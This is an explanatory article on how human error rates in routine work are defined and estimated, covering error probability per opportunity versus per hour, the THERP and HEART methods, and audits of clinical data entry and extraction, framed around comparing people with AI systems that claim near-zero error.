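# Human error rates per hour in routine work, and whether AI systems can reach near-zero error

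## What an error rate measures

People who do routine work, such as typing records, dispensing medicines or setting switches in a control room, make errors at a low but persistent rate. Engineers, psychologists and auditors have spent decades trying to measure that rate, because a hospital or a power plant has to know how often a step goes wrong before it can decide how much checking the step needs. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, programs that learn from data to read, write or make decisions, now do some of the same work, and their makers often promote them as a way to bring errors close to zero. Whether they can depends partly on the systems and partly on how the error rate is calculated. The term can refer to several different quantities, and an AI system can look far better than a person on one of them and worse on another.

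### Errors, opportunities and hours

The psychologist James Reason acknowledges in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (2008) that there is no universally agreed definition of error, though most people accept that it involves some kind of deviation. For comparing people with machines, a workable definition of an error is an action or output that departs from what the task required, whether or not it causes harm.

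Leaving harm out of the definition of an error keeps luck from affecting the count. In their handbook on human reliability for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Swain and Guttmann give the example of coffee that spills in a control room and lands on the floor instead of the control panel. They call this a "no-cost error" and want someone to act on it, because the next spill may hit the panel.

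An error count also depends on what the task is taken to require. Marc Green, in *Understanding Human "Error"*, imagines a highway with lanes seven feet wide and cars about six feet wide. A driver who drifts one foot from the centre enters the next lane, which counts as an error, but the same drift in an ordinary twelve-foot lane does not. Similarly, in clerical work, an auditor who accepts "Rd" for "Road" will find fewer errors in a file than one who does not. A comparison between people and a machine is therefore worthless if the machine's work is marked more leniently.

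An opportunity is one occasion on which an error could occur, such as one field to type or one switch to set. The error probability is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities. A clerk who gets 3 fields wrong in 1,000 has an error probability of 0.3%. Swain and Guttmann call this the human error probability, and define the reliability of a task as one minus this probability, here 99.7%. They had called it the "human error rate" in earlier work, but dropped that phrase in the NRC handbook because some readers believe that a rate must involve time.

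Anyone reporting an error rate also needs to state the size of each opportunity for error, such as a keystroke, a field or a form. If each field takes eight keystrokes, the clerk's error rate of 0.3% per field is roughly 0.04% per keystroke. If a form has 25 fields, about 7% of forms will contain at least one error. All three rates describe the same typing, so a seller could quote whichever makes a product look best.

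An error rate per hour does involve time:

errors per hour = opportunities per hour × error probability

An hourly error rate depends on how fast the work is done as well as how accurately. A clerk who gets 0.3% of fields wrong makes 3 errors an hour at 1,000 fields an hour, but only 0.6 at 200 fields an hour. (The 0.3% is a round number for illustration; audits of real data entry provide measured rates.) A hypothetical program that fills in a million fields an hour and gets one in 100,000 wrong makes 10 errors an hour, more than three times the faster clerk's total. Comparing the two by the hour therefore favors the clerk, even though the program is 300 times as accurate per field. The program is the better choice for a fixed job of a million fields, because it would make 10 errors and the clerk would make 3,000.

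For many engineering calculations about whether equipment will be available, Swain and Guttmann want the probability of at least one error on a given task in an hour. This is easy to confuse with the count of errors per hour, which can exceed one. If errors on different fields are independent, the probability is about 95% for the fast clerk and about 45% for the slow one.

Some errors never get out of the room, because the person who made them, or a colleague, or a piece of software, notices and puts them right. What remains after all checking and correction is residual error:

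residual errors per hour = opportunities per hour × error probability × (1 − share caught)

"Caught" has to mean found and corrected. If the clerk rereads each record and fixes 70% of the errors, the rate falls from 3 an hour to 0.9. This gives three places where a machine might improve on a person and where a comparison can go wrong. A common mistake is to compare a person's errors before checking with a machine's errors after checking.

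### Slips, lapses and mistakes

People make different kinds of errors in different kinds of work, and this affects how often errors happen and how many get caught. Reason sorts errors by intention. In a slip or a lapse, the person has the right plan but fails to carry it out. A slip is a wrong action, and a lapse is a failure of memory, often an omission. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the plan is wrong. In Reason's medical examples, a doctor who writes 5 milligrams on a prescription instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse. A doctor who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease has made a mistake, and so has a junior doctor who doesn't adjust the dose because they don't know the disease requires it.

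The distinction between those two errors comes from Jens Rasmussen, who studied how people process information in industrial tasks and described three levels of performance. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) illustrates them with driving. An experienced driver steers and holds speed almost automatically, which is skill-based work. Giving way at a junction is rule-based work, because the driver has to recognise the situation and apply a rule that fits it. Finding a new route around a traffic jam, with no ready answer, is knowledge-based work. The term "knowledge-based" misleads people, and the Department of Energy suggests that "lack of knowledge" mode might be a better name, because the person has run out of rules and has to think from first principles. Slips and lapses occur at the skill-based level, and mistakes occur at the other two.

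Skill-based errors happen because practice frees a person from having to attend to each movement. Attention drifts, and a familiar routine takes over at the wrong moment. Reason estimates that about 40% of absent-minded slips are intrusions of this kind, and calls absent-mindedness "the penalty we pay for being skilled". In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove with a single-decker. A low railway bridge sheared off the top deck, and six people died. In the NRC handbook, Swain and Guttmann write that telling skilled operators to be more careful is usually pointless for preventing their rare errors, and recommend collecting data on the conditions in which those errors happen.

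*Human Error Types* (2024), a page on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, puts 61% of errors at the skill-based level, 27% at the rule-based level and 11% at the knowledge-based level. The order reverses when errors are counted per opportunity, because people perform far more skill-based actions than any other kind. SKYbrary does not give a source for the percentages, though its reading list includes Reason's 1990 book *Human Error*. The reversal does come from Reason. A table from his book, reproduced in the blog post *Human Error* (2005), says that skill-based errors may be numerous but are a small proportion of the opportunities for them, while the other kinds are few but frequent relative to their opportunities.

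The Department of Energy has a different split, for the nuclear industry, along with rough odds of error at each level.

| Level of work | Share of errors, SKYbrary | Share of errors, U.S. Department of Energy | Chance of error per opportunity, U.S. Department of Energy | Errors found and corrected, SKYbrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 61% | 25% | under 1 in 10,000, in ideal conditions | about 70% |
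| Rule-based | 27% | 60% | about 1 in 1,000 | about 50% |
| Knowledge-based | 11% | 15% | 1 in 10 to 1 in 2 | about 25% |

None of this is strong evidence. The U.S. Department of Energy took its split from a consultancy's internal study and its odds for knowledge-based work from a 1997 conversation with Reason. It also puts roughly 90% of a person's daily activities at the skill-based level, citing a newspaper article on hypnotherapy.

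The two splits differ on which level produces the most errors in total. Part of the gap may arise because people fix most of their slips on the spot, so fewer slips get recorded. If SKYbrary's correction shares are taken at face value, the skill-based share falls from 61% of all errors to about 46% of uncorrected ones, and the knowledge-based share nearly doubles, to 21%. The skill-based share is then closer to the nuclear industry's 25%, though still well above it, but the knowledge-based share rises past the nuclear 15%, so correction can explain only part of the gap. If 90% of activity is skill-based, both splits give it the lowest error rate per opportunity, with the remaining activity about six times as error-prone on SKYbrary's split and 27 times on the nuclear one. People are therefore most reliable, per action, at routine, practised work, and a machine that takes over such work has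 a low human error probability to beat.

### Long tasks and nines

Most jobs consist of many steps, and a small error probability per step can add up to a large one for the job. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, they all succeed with probability pⁿ. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026), a paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work needs, gives the example of a 100-step task, which succeeds 36.6% of the time if each step is 99% reliable and 0.6% of the time if each step is 95% reliable.

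Engineers often express reliability in nines, where 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine cuts errors by a factor of ten. At 1,000 fields an hour, two nines means 10 errors an hour, three nines means one, and five nines means one error every hundred hours. Over a 100-step task, three nines per step gives about a 90% chance of finishing the whole task without an error, and four nines gives about 99%.

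Liang uses the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's phrase "march of nines" to describe how each additional nine of reliability takes roughly as much engineering effort as the one before. This is an observation from practice, not a law. If it holds, a system that went from 90% to 99% quickly may still need most of the engineering work.

Checking work along the way makes long tasks more reliable, for both people and machines. Liang's formula gives the number of steps a system can run before its chance of making no errors drops below a target. For a target of 80%, somebody has to check every 4 steps at 95% reliability per step, every 22 steps at 99%, and every 223 steps at 99.9%. If a worker with 99% reliability catches and fixes 70% of the errors within each step before moving on, reliability rises to 99.7% per step, and the chance of completing the 100-step task without an error rises to about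 74%.

All of these calculations assume that errors are independent, but real steps often fail together. Swain and Guttmann describe one person who calibrates two gauges in succession, with a 5% chance of error on each. If the two tasks are independent, the person gets both wrong 0.25% of the time. If an error on the first guarantees an error on the second, and success guarantees success, the person gets both wrong 5% of the time, twenty times as often. The chance of getting both right also rises, from 90.25% to 95%, because the errors now occur in the same runs. This dependence helps when a long chain of steps must all go right, but it defeats the purpose of a second gauge meant to back up the first. The NRC handbook acknowledges that analysts often assume independence for convenience, even where it may be unjustified.

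### Three meanings of zero error

A claim of "zero error" can mean that nobody saw an error in a sample, that no error is possible on a defined set of inputs, or that no error will ever occur in open use. Advertisers tend to switch between these meanings, which are very different.

A clerk with a 0.3% chance of error on each field will type 200 fields without an error about 55% of the time. A tester who finds no errors in 200 fields can therefore conclude that the clerk's error rate is probably not very high, but not that it is zero. The same applies to a program with the same error probability.

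Showing that no error is possible takes a different kind of evidence, which is available for some tasks. A program that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 99 has only 10,000 possible inputs, so a tester can run them all. If every answer is right, and the program always gives the same output for the same input, its error rate on that set is known to be zero. For sets too large to test in full, a mathematical proof can sometimes establish the same result. Either guarantee covers only the inputs in the set and the written requirement, and it holds only while the program runs as designed. No such guarantee is possible for people, even on a tiny set, because a person who added 7 and 8 correctly this morning may get it wrong this afternoon.

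A system in open use must handle whatever inputs arrive, including smudged forms, new abbreviations and surnames entered in the wrong box. Testers cannot list all these inputs in advance, so no finite test can show that the system will never make an error. James Reason holds that human errors cannot be eradicated, only anticipated and managed. For machines in open use, the testable claim is near-zero error, meaning that the probability of error is below a stated, very small bound for stated inputs and conditions.

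A claim about an error rate should include the test conditions because of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases it handles in use. A program that is 99.999% accurate on typed forms may have a much higher error rate on handwritten ones, and nobody can tell from the test on typed forms how much higher.

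## Expert estimates: "five errors an hour" and the tables of human error probability

Safety trainers often say that people make about five errors an hour. The figure also appears in trade magazines and on consultants' websites, usually with the reassurance that most of the errors do no harm. Engineers who include human error in a risk calculation for a power plant instead estimate the probability of error for each action in a task, then adjust it for the conditions. Their estimates also rely heavily on expert judgement, but an outsider can at least see how they were calculated.

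### The hourly figures

In the 2018 blog post *Performance modes and reducing human error*, the consultant Teresa Mullen credits the figure of five to a study by the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry body, but gives no title, date or method for the study. The post also quotes Shane Bush, an American trainer who had given the same average a year earlier in *SeminarFest 2017 Preview*, an interview for the American Society of Safety Professionals. Bush added that pilots in a NASA study averaged about 11 errors an hour in emergencies and unusual circumstances, and he put the rate under more normal conditions at three to seven. The interviewer had asked when and how NASA conducted its studies, but Bush did not say.

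In Safety+Health's *Human and organizational performance*, consultant John F. Kowalski estimates four to seven errors an hour. *Reducing Errors and Improving Safety Through a Human-Performance Initiative*, in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, puts the average worker's rate at 10 to 12. A question-and-answer web page, *How many mistakes do humans make an hour?*, attributes a rate of three to six an hour to unnamed research, but a few lines later puts the average American worker's total at 118 mistakes a year. At three to six an hour, the total for a 2,000-hour working year would be 6,000 to 12,000.

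The daily totals are no more reliable. SafeStart's *The Irony and Agony of Human Error*, an article by a training company's co-founder, gives "about 5 per hour or around 80 a day", which is five errors an hour for 16 waking hours. ISHN's *Improving quality production efficiency and customer relations* gives 500 to 1,000 mistakes a year "or 15-30 per day", but 15 a day would be nearly 5,500 a year.

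No known study with a described method supports any of these figures. Bush's NASA numbers may be their common source, since five is the midpoint of three to seven and 10 to 12 is centered on 11. That is a guess based only on the numbers, and even if it is right, the original source is an unidentified study of pilots. Observers have counted errors in real cockpits, and auditors have counted them in data entry, but a count from one job cannot establish an average for everybody.

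These sources also define error too loosely for a meaningful count. Bush defines an error as "doing something you didn't intend to do". This excludes a doctor who carefully applies the wrong formula, because the doctor meant to apply it, but includes almost any fumble. The SafeStart article counts a lower-case letter in a draft title and a stubbed toe as errors. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), treat a stumble in speech as an error, though one that rarely matters. Anyone who counted every stumble and typing slip could find more than five errors in a few minutes.

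Even with a perfect definition of error, one hourly rate could not fit all tasks, because tasks differ in pace and difficulty. Mullen's post gives an average of five errors an hour, but it also gives separate odds of error for skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based work. Those odds are much the same as the ones given by the U.S. Department of Energy and by Sandia National Laboratories' *Fundamentals of Human Performance (HPI100)* (2010), a staff training course. At 1 in 10,000, a person would need to perform 50,000 skill-based actions an hour, or about 14 a second, to make five errors. At 1 in 1,000, they would need 5,000 rule-based actions, and at 1 in 2, only ten knowledge-based ones.

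The trainers mostly use the figure of five errors an hour to persuade managers that punishing people for slips is pointless. Mullen argues that neither punishment nor reward can stop people from doing what they never meant to do, an argument that doesn't depend on whether the true rate is one error an hour or fifty. The figure becomes a problem when someone treats it as a measurement and compares a machine's error rate with it.

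### THERP: from a task to a probability

Engineers have been estimating human error since the 1950s, when Sandia studied it in aircraft weapons systems, according to Kelly and Boring. The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP, which Swain and Guttmann set out in their 1983 handbook for the NRC. The name predates their decision to drop the phrase "human error rate". *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) explains how to apply THERP, using the example of operators responding to a small leak of reactor coolant.

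The analyst first visits the plant and questions operators until able to perform the task, or at least to fully understand how an operator does it. The analyst then breaks the task into small steps and lists the likely errors at each one. An error of omission is skipping a step, and an error of commission is doing it wrongly, such as by choosing the wrong switch.

The list depends on how the controls are laid out. In one step of the coolant example, operators adjust four valves from a single panel and treat this as one job, so Bell and Swain allow for a single omission that covers all four. A similar switch sits next to the fourth, so they also allow for an operator who adjusts valves 2, 3 and 4 and that switch. Four other switches are on a ventilation room wall among dozens that look like them, and Bell and Swain allow for a separate selection error on each. They allow for no selection error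 on a valve that sits alone in a stairwell, because there is nothing to confuse it with.

The analyst then gives each error a nominal probability, which is a best estimate for a typical case and usually comes from the handbook's tables. Most values for nuclear plant tasks are around 1 in 1,000. The values are for a plant in normal operation, with staff who have at least six months in the job, tolerable light and noise, and no protective clothing. Each value comes with a range that is supposed to cover roughly the 5th to the 95th percentile of cases. Bell and Swain say these ranges are subjective, not statistical confidence limits.

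The analyst then adjusts the probability for local conditions, which the handbook calls performance shaping factors. Very poor labels raise it toward the top of its range, and a good equipment-tagging system may lower it.

The analyst also has to allow for dependence between steps. Later in the coolant example, the operator uses the level in a water tank to decide when to begin a series of valve changes. An operator who forgets to watch the tank will miss all of them, so the analyst counts one omission for the whole series. Finally, the analyst allows for recovery, the chance that someone catches an error and corrects it in time.

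An event tree is a diagram that combines these estimates. Each possible error is a fork with a success branch and a failure branch, and the probability of any path is the product of the probabilities along it. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator has a 0.3% chance of forgetting to close a valve and, if they remember, a 0.3% chance of choosing the wrong switch. The operator avoids both errors with probability 0.997 × 0.997, or about 99.4%, so the chance of failure is about 0.6%. If bad labels double the chance of choosing the wrong switch, the chance of failure rises to about 0.9%. A second operator who checks the valve and misses one error in ten reduces that to about 0.09%, but one who trusts the first operator and misses half the errors reduces it only to about 0.45%.

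Bell and Swain often leave recovery until last to save work, because the analyst can drop any sequence of errors that would be too unlikely to matter even if no one caught the errors. For doubtful values, they recommend a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes one number at a time and sees how much the final result changes. If it barely changes, the analyst can keep the original guess.

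The method excludes sabotage and seldom covers actions that nobody asked for. An analyst usually estimates the chance that an operator picks a wrong switch without predicting which switch or what it would do to the plant.

### HEART: a nominal value and its multipliers

THERP takes time and a trained specialist. Jerry Williams proposed a quicker method in 1985, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, or HEART. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) reports its use in healthcare, rail, aviation and offshore engineering as well as nuclear power. The analyst matches the whole task to one of nine generic types instead of listing every step. The ninth type covers tasks that don't fit the other eight. Each type has a nominal error probability. The right-hand column below multiplies this probability by 60 actions an hour, a pace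 nobody could keep up for the harder tasks.

| HEART task type | Nominal error probability | Expected errors at 60 actions an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Totally unfamiliar, done at speed with no idea of the likely consequences | 0.55 | 33 |
| Changing the state of a system in one attempt, without supervision or procedures | 0.26 | 15.6 |
| Complex, needing a high level of comprehension and skill | 0.16 | 9.6 |
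| Fairly routine, done rapidly or with scant attention | 0.09 | 5.4 |
| Routine, highly practised and rapid, needing little skill | 0.02 | 1.2 |
| Changing the state of a system by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 | 0.18 |
| Completely familiar, well designed and highly practised | 0.0004 | 0.024 |
| Responding to a system's command with help from automated supervision | 0.00002 | 0.0012 |

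The highest and lowest values differ by a factor of 27,500. A fairly routine task done once a minute with scant attention would produce 5.4 errors an hour, which is close to the trainers' figure of five only because of the assumed pace.

HEART then adjusts the nominal value for up to 38 error-producing conditions, such as noise, fatigue or lack of time. Each has a multiplier, which is the most that the condition could raise the error probability. The analyst judges what share of that maximum effect applies, from 0 to 1, and calculates:

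error probability = nominal value × [(multiplier − 1) × share applying + 1]

Each condition present has its own bracket, and the analyst multiplies the brackets together. A bracket ranges from 1, when none of the effect applies, to the full multiplier, when all of it applies.

A worker who does 60 routine, rapid, low-skill actions an hour should make 1.2 errors an hour at the nominal error probability of 0.02. Shortage of time has a multiplier of 11. If half of its effect applies, the error probability is multiplied by (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 6, which raises it to 0.12 and the expected total to 7.2 errors an hour. A worker doing 60 completely familiar, well-designed actions an hour without time pressure should make 0.024 errors an hour, or about one every 42 hours, which is 1/300 of the rushed worker's rate.

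The share of an effect that applies is a matter of opinion, and it strongly affects the estimate. An analyst who thinks 20% of the time pressure effect applies to the first worker will predict 3.6 errors an hour, while a colleague who thinks 80% applies will predict 10.8. The formula can also give impossible results when an analyst combines several conditions. If the hurried worker is also fully distracted, with a multiplier of 4, and working at three in the morning, with a multiplier of 2.4, the error probability becomes 0.12 × 4 × 2.4, or about 1.15. Analysts have to keep the result below 1, and a result near that limit is a sign that the conditions overlap or that the task belongs in a different row.

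### Checking the multipliers

Williams chose the original multipliers when the research was scattered and hard to search. Bell and Williams later checked them against three decades of newer work. They assessed about 25,000 papers, abstracts and internet sources, and kept 180 papers. Each had at least 10 people in each condition, participants who resembled the working population, and usable counts of errors rather than only reaction times.

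They concluded that 32 of the 38 conditions could stay as they were, revised six and added two.

| Condition | Original multiplier | Multiplier after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity with the task | 17 | 17 |
| Shortage of time | 11 | 11 |
| Distraction or interruption | none | up to 4 |
| Inconsistent displays and procedures | 1.2 | 3 |
| Time of day, best to worst | none | 2.4 |
| High emotional stress | 1.3 | 2 |
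| Poor or hostile environment | 1.15 | 2 |
| Disrupted sleep | 1.1 | 1.2 for every 24 hours of lost sleep |
| Extra team members | 1.03 | 1.2 |
| Age, for recall, recognition and detection tasks | 1.02 | 1.16 for every 10 years from 25 to 85 |

People are most reliable at about four in the afternoon and least reliable at about three in the morning. In the experiments Bell and Williams reviewed, distraction raised errors by a factor of two to four. This surprised them, and they write that one might expect a major disruption to raise errors by several orders of magnitude.

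Some of these numbers are based on very little evidence. The new multiplier for extra team members comes from two old studies and one recent one. The recent study found that people were more likely to fail a driving test when another candidate was present. On stress, one study found almost no effect, and another found that anxious people made 2.2 times as many errors. Bell and Williams looked at how the results clustered, estimated a worst case and used their own judgement about outliers.

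The 32 unchanged conditions support HEART less than they seem to, because Bell and Williams kept a multiplier not only when new evidence supported it but also when no new evidence challenged it. For example, they found no systematic research on conflicts between short-term and long-term objectives. Williams was also reviewing his own method, and his company and the UK's Health and Safety Executive jointly paid for the work. This doesn't mean the multipliers are wrong. The conditions with large multipliers, such as unfamiliarity and time pressure, probably do have large effects. Bell and Williams themselves say the remaining doubt is about the size of the effects, not whether they exist.

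The American regulator, the NRC, has taken a broader approach to the lack of data. About fifty methods of human reliability analysis exist worldwide. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft NRC report, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra write that many of the conventional methods lack a strong basis in data, and that the resulting uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions. They therefore collect error data from plant operations, simulators, other industries and laboratory experiments, and sort it into one scheme of 27 tables.

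The first 20 tables cover the effects of single factors, such as task complexity, noise and mental fatigue. Another lists the lowest error probabilities, for people working in the best conditions. Others cover dependence, recovery and the combined effects of several factors. The tables on combined effects matter for HEART because its formula assumes that the effects multiply. The NRC tables reduce the reliance on opinion, but they still include expert judgement alongside the counts.

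A more direct check is to have analysts predict how often operators will fail and then watch real crews. According to Kelly and Boring, one such benchmarking exercise took place at the Halden research project in Norway in 2006–2010. As part of the International HRA Empirical Study, Bye and colleagues compared several methods' predictions with how crews in a simulator handled a ruptured steam generator tube. Bell and Williams cite this work among validation studies that found HEART's results "broadly correlate with known data" and give insights equivalent to those of more complicated methods.

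Correlation is a limited test of accuracy, though, because a method whose estimates were all ten times too high would still rank the tasks perfectly. Low probabilities are also hard to verify in simulators, because 100 runs would probably show no errors whether the chance of an error was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

### Old data and new screens

Critics have complained for decades that these methods turn opinions into numbers. A National Academies panel on the nuclear industry warned that more work on subjective estimates would produce only "additional guesses", and wanted research into the causes of error instead. In *You Can't Count Errors*, a chapter of *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects to counting errors at all. He writes that managers like error counts but are wrong to assume that a system gets safer as the count goes down.

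Bell and Swain conceded much of this at the start, in 1983. They listed a "dearth of actuarial data" and a shortage of verified models among the method's sources of uncertainty, and wrote that most of the handbook's probabilities were extrapolated from work outside nuclear plants. They expected a new data bank and simulator exercises to reduce the problem considerably. Nearly four decades later, Xing and colleagues still described the data basis of many methods as weak.

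Bell and Swain defend the extrapolation by arguing that people behave in much the same way wherever they do the same kind of task. Reading a dial or choosing one switch from a row calls for the same behaviour in a chemical plant as in a nuclear one, and they suggest that the name of the facility may be the only real difference. They also tell analysts to use better data wherever they can find it. Bell and Williams make a similar case for HEART, arguing that analysts can apply each multiplier with confidence to tasks that nobody has studied because it draws on many studies.

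This defence is fairly convincing for dials and switches but much less so for computer screens. *The Assurance of Human Computer Interfaces and Interactions* (2020), a review consultants wrote for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, notes that plant designers still typically rely on methods that predate computer interfaces. Earlier work for the regulator had shown that such methods can be poor at quantifying errors on those interfaces. Many of the errors in Bell and Swain's example come from where a switch is, as with the lookalike beside the fourth valve control. On a screen, the adjacent controls change with every page, and an operator first has to find the right page.

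The bigger gap is in errors of thought, such as misreading a situation or making a bad decision. Most of the probabilities in the THERP handbook concern rule-based actions, and Bell and Swain had little information on how often people make errors of thought. The ONR review found that methods for identifying and quantifying such errors were still not fully developed in 2020. It therefore puts more weight on showing that designers looked for likely errors and removed them than on the final probability.

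Bell and Williams's results partly support the critics. Of the six multipliers they revised, the one for inconsistent displays and procedures rose by the largest factor, from 1.2 to 3, and they based that change on only a few studies. Xing and colleagues hope their scheme will better cover equipment developed after the data were collected, because it starts from how people detect, understand, decide and act.

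The tables are most useful for finding the steps and conditions that make errors much more likely. They are much too rough to show whether a person or a machine makes fewer errors when the two rates are close. For example, a seller might measure a program's error rate at 1% and compare it with HEART's 2% for routine work. The program's rate comes from a count, but HEART's is an estimate, which rises to 12% for the same worker if an analyst assumes moderate time pressure.

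## Errors counted in audits, experiments and observation of people

Errors in clerical work are relatively easy to count because the work leaves a record. An auditor compares a sample of fields from a finished database with the original documents. Medical researchers have published dozens of these audits, because a few wrong numbers can change the result of a drug trial. Errors in watching a screen or flying an aircraft leave less of a trace, so psychologists have counted them in experiments, and observers have recorded them while watching people at work.

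### Typing and copying

Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled error rates from papers published between 1978 and 2008, keeping 84 of 93 papers after removing outliers. The papers cover four ways of getting information into a database. In medical record abstraction, a person reads a patient's chart for the facts the study needs and records them. In single entry, one person types the answers from a structured form. In double entry, two people type the same form independently and a third settles any differences. In optical scanning, software reads the marks or characters on the page. The last column below converts each pooled rate to an hourly rate for a team that completes 1,000 fields an hour.

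| Method | Pooled error rate per field | Range across studies | Errors an hour at 1,000 completed fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical record abstraction | 6.57% | 0.70% to 27.84% | 66 |
| Optical scanning | 0.74% | 0.02% to 3.58% | 7.4 |
| Single entry | 0.29% | 0.04% to 6.50% | 2.9 |
| Double entry | 0.14% | 0.04% to 0.33% | 1.4 |

The assumed pace of 1,000 fields an hour suits typing best. Someone who has to search a chart for each fact might complete 100 fields an hour, and so make 6.6 errors an hour instead of 66. Double entry halves the errors but takes at least twice the working time, because it needs two typists.

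Abstraction is about 23 times as error-prone as single entry, probably because it takes rules and judgement as well as practised skill. A typist copies what is in the box, while an abstractor may find three blood pressures in a chart and have to decide which one to record for the study.

With single entry, the worst database had an error rate about 160 times that of the best. Some of that difference comes from how auditors count errors. Garza and colleagues cite earlier work in which counting rules alone changed an error rate by a factor of two or more. Some auditors mark a date wrong unless it matches exactly, while others allow a few days either way. Some leave out blank fields, and some count a field several times because the software copied it to several places.

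The pooled rates are probably too low. Garza and colleagues suspect that researchers tend to choose counting rules that make their data look good, and that those with bad data are less likely to publish the error rate. Only eight of the papers had a comparison group. The review also stops in 2008, around the time clinical trials were moving to web forms that flag odd values as the user types, so today's rates may be lower. The review itself also contains errors. One person copied the figures from the papers, then copied a tenth of them again at least a year later, and the reliability of the error rates was 86%.

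An audit of finished records counts only the errors that remain, so it misses a wrong key that a typist hits and then deletes. If typists fix 70% of their slips, the share SKYbrary gives for skill-based errors, the 0.29% that remains implies an error probability of about 1% before correction.

### What a second typist catches

If two typists each got 0.29% of fields wrong, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on the same field 0.00084% of the time, or once in about 119,000 fields. The pooled error rate for double entry is about 170 times as high. If errors were independent, even fewer than 0.00084% of fields would end up wrong, because an error only gets through the comparison if both typists enter the same wrong value.

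Part of the gap may come from comparing different studies. The projects that used double entry may have had messier forms. Their auditors may also have checked the database against patients' charts instead of the forms, in which case a mistake already on a form would count as a data-entry error even if both typists copied the form correctly.

*Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms* (Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen, 2012) compared the three methods on the same 398 questionnaires, which came from 200 hip-replacement patients in Denmark and had 21,608 tick-box fields in all. Single entry produced eight errors, double entry one, and scanning one. The second typist therefore cut errors by a factor of eight, though this estimate is shaky because it depends on a single error. If the two typists had made errors independently at the single-entry rate, both would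 have been expected to get the same field wrong about 0.003 times in the whole set.

The Danish study also shows how much the error rate depends on what counts as an opportunity for error. The eight single-entry errors affected 2% of questionnaires, 0.17% of questions and 0.04% of fields. The rate per field is low partly because every tick box counts as a field, including the ones the patient left empty.

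The scanner did well on tick boxes, but when it could not interpret an answer, it stopped and waited for a person to enter the right code. This happened for at most 2.2% of answers on most of the questionnaires, but for 20% on the one question where patients wrote a number by hand. On those handwritten numbers, the scanner still made three errors in 297 fields, compared with two for single entry and one for double entry. These counts are too small to rank the methods.

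Paulsen and colleagues treated an entry as correct whenever all three methods agreed, and checked the paper records only when they differed. They would therefore have missed any error common to all three, such as both typists and the scanner reading a smudged 1 as a 7.

A much larger project also could not detect errors that both typists made in the same way. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* describes double entry at four study sites, where between 0.015% and 2.12% of fields contained errors. After a supervisor corrected them, the final error rate was 0% at every site, but that figure covers only the errors that double entry had flagged.

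The West African figures also show that typing errors cluster. At the Dangassa site, double entry found errors in 23,099 of about 1.5 million fields, or 1.54%. Each participant had roughly 1,000 fields, so a calculation that treated errors in each field as independent would predict almost no error-free records. In fact, 56% of the 1,492 participants had no errors, and the rest averaged 35 each. A typist who skips a page or picks up the wrong form would produce this pattern.

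Many researchers check entries by eye instead of having the data typed a second time. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to single entry, double entry or visual checking. Each student typed 30 data sheets. Visual checking left about 30 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than single entry, which had no check. The remaining errors gave 66% of the visual checkers a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a measure of how consistently the questions in a test measure the same thing. Some values were off by more than 0.40, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

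Barchard, Freeman and colleagues later planted errors in 20 typed data sheets and asked 412 undergraduates to find and fix them (*Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, 2019). Some typed the data again (double entry), some compared the entries by eye, and others read the data aloud, alone or with a partner. Double entry was the most accurate method, but it was slow and still left errors. In every such case, the students had made the two sets of entries match each other without looking back at the original sheet, sometimes adding a new error to the data. Barchard and colleagues suggest having a different person settle the mismatches.

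The typists were students in a laboratory, with no stake in the data. Professional typists would probably make fewer errors with any method, and the thirtyfold gap may not hold for them. Estimates of how much a second typist reduces errors range from a factor of two in the pooled audits to eight in the Danish forms and about 30 among the students. If two typists each made errors independently at a rate of 0.29%, the factor would be about 345.

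### Extracting numbers from research papers

Double-checking works less well when the first pass is hard. Researchers who combine the results of many clinical trials have to copy figures from each published paper, where the figures may be in a table, in the text or under an unexpected name. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, gave this job to 100 postgraduate students at three centres in China. Each student was given ten trials of a drug and ten trials of a surgical treatment, in random order. For each trial, they had to extract the number of patients in each of two groups and the number in each group who had a particular side effect.

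The students got 35% of the numbers wrong, and about 62% of the trials had at least one wrong number. A set of ten trials, with 40 numbers, took a median of about 1.3 hours, so the students extracted about 30 numbers an hour and got nearly 11 of them wrong. A typist at the pooled single-entry rate would have to type about 3,700 fields an hour to make as many errors.

The students then compared their answers in pairs and discussed every disagreement until they agreed on an answer. This reduced the share of wrong numbers to 22%. The share would have fallen to about 12% if the two students' errors had been independent and every disagreement had ended with the right answer.

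The type of error explains part of the shortfall. The share of trials with a numerical error fell from 52% before checking to 30% after. But in another 10% of trials, the students had matched figures to the wrong group of patients, and this share rose slightly after checking, to 13%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the pairs focused on whether the numbers were right and overlooked which group they belonged to.

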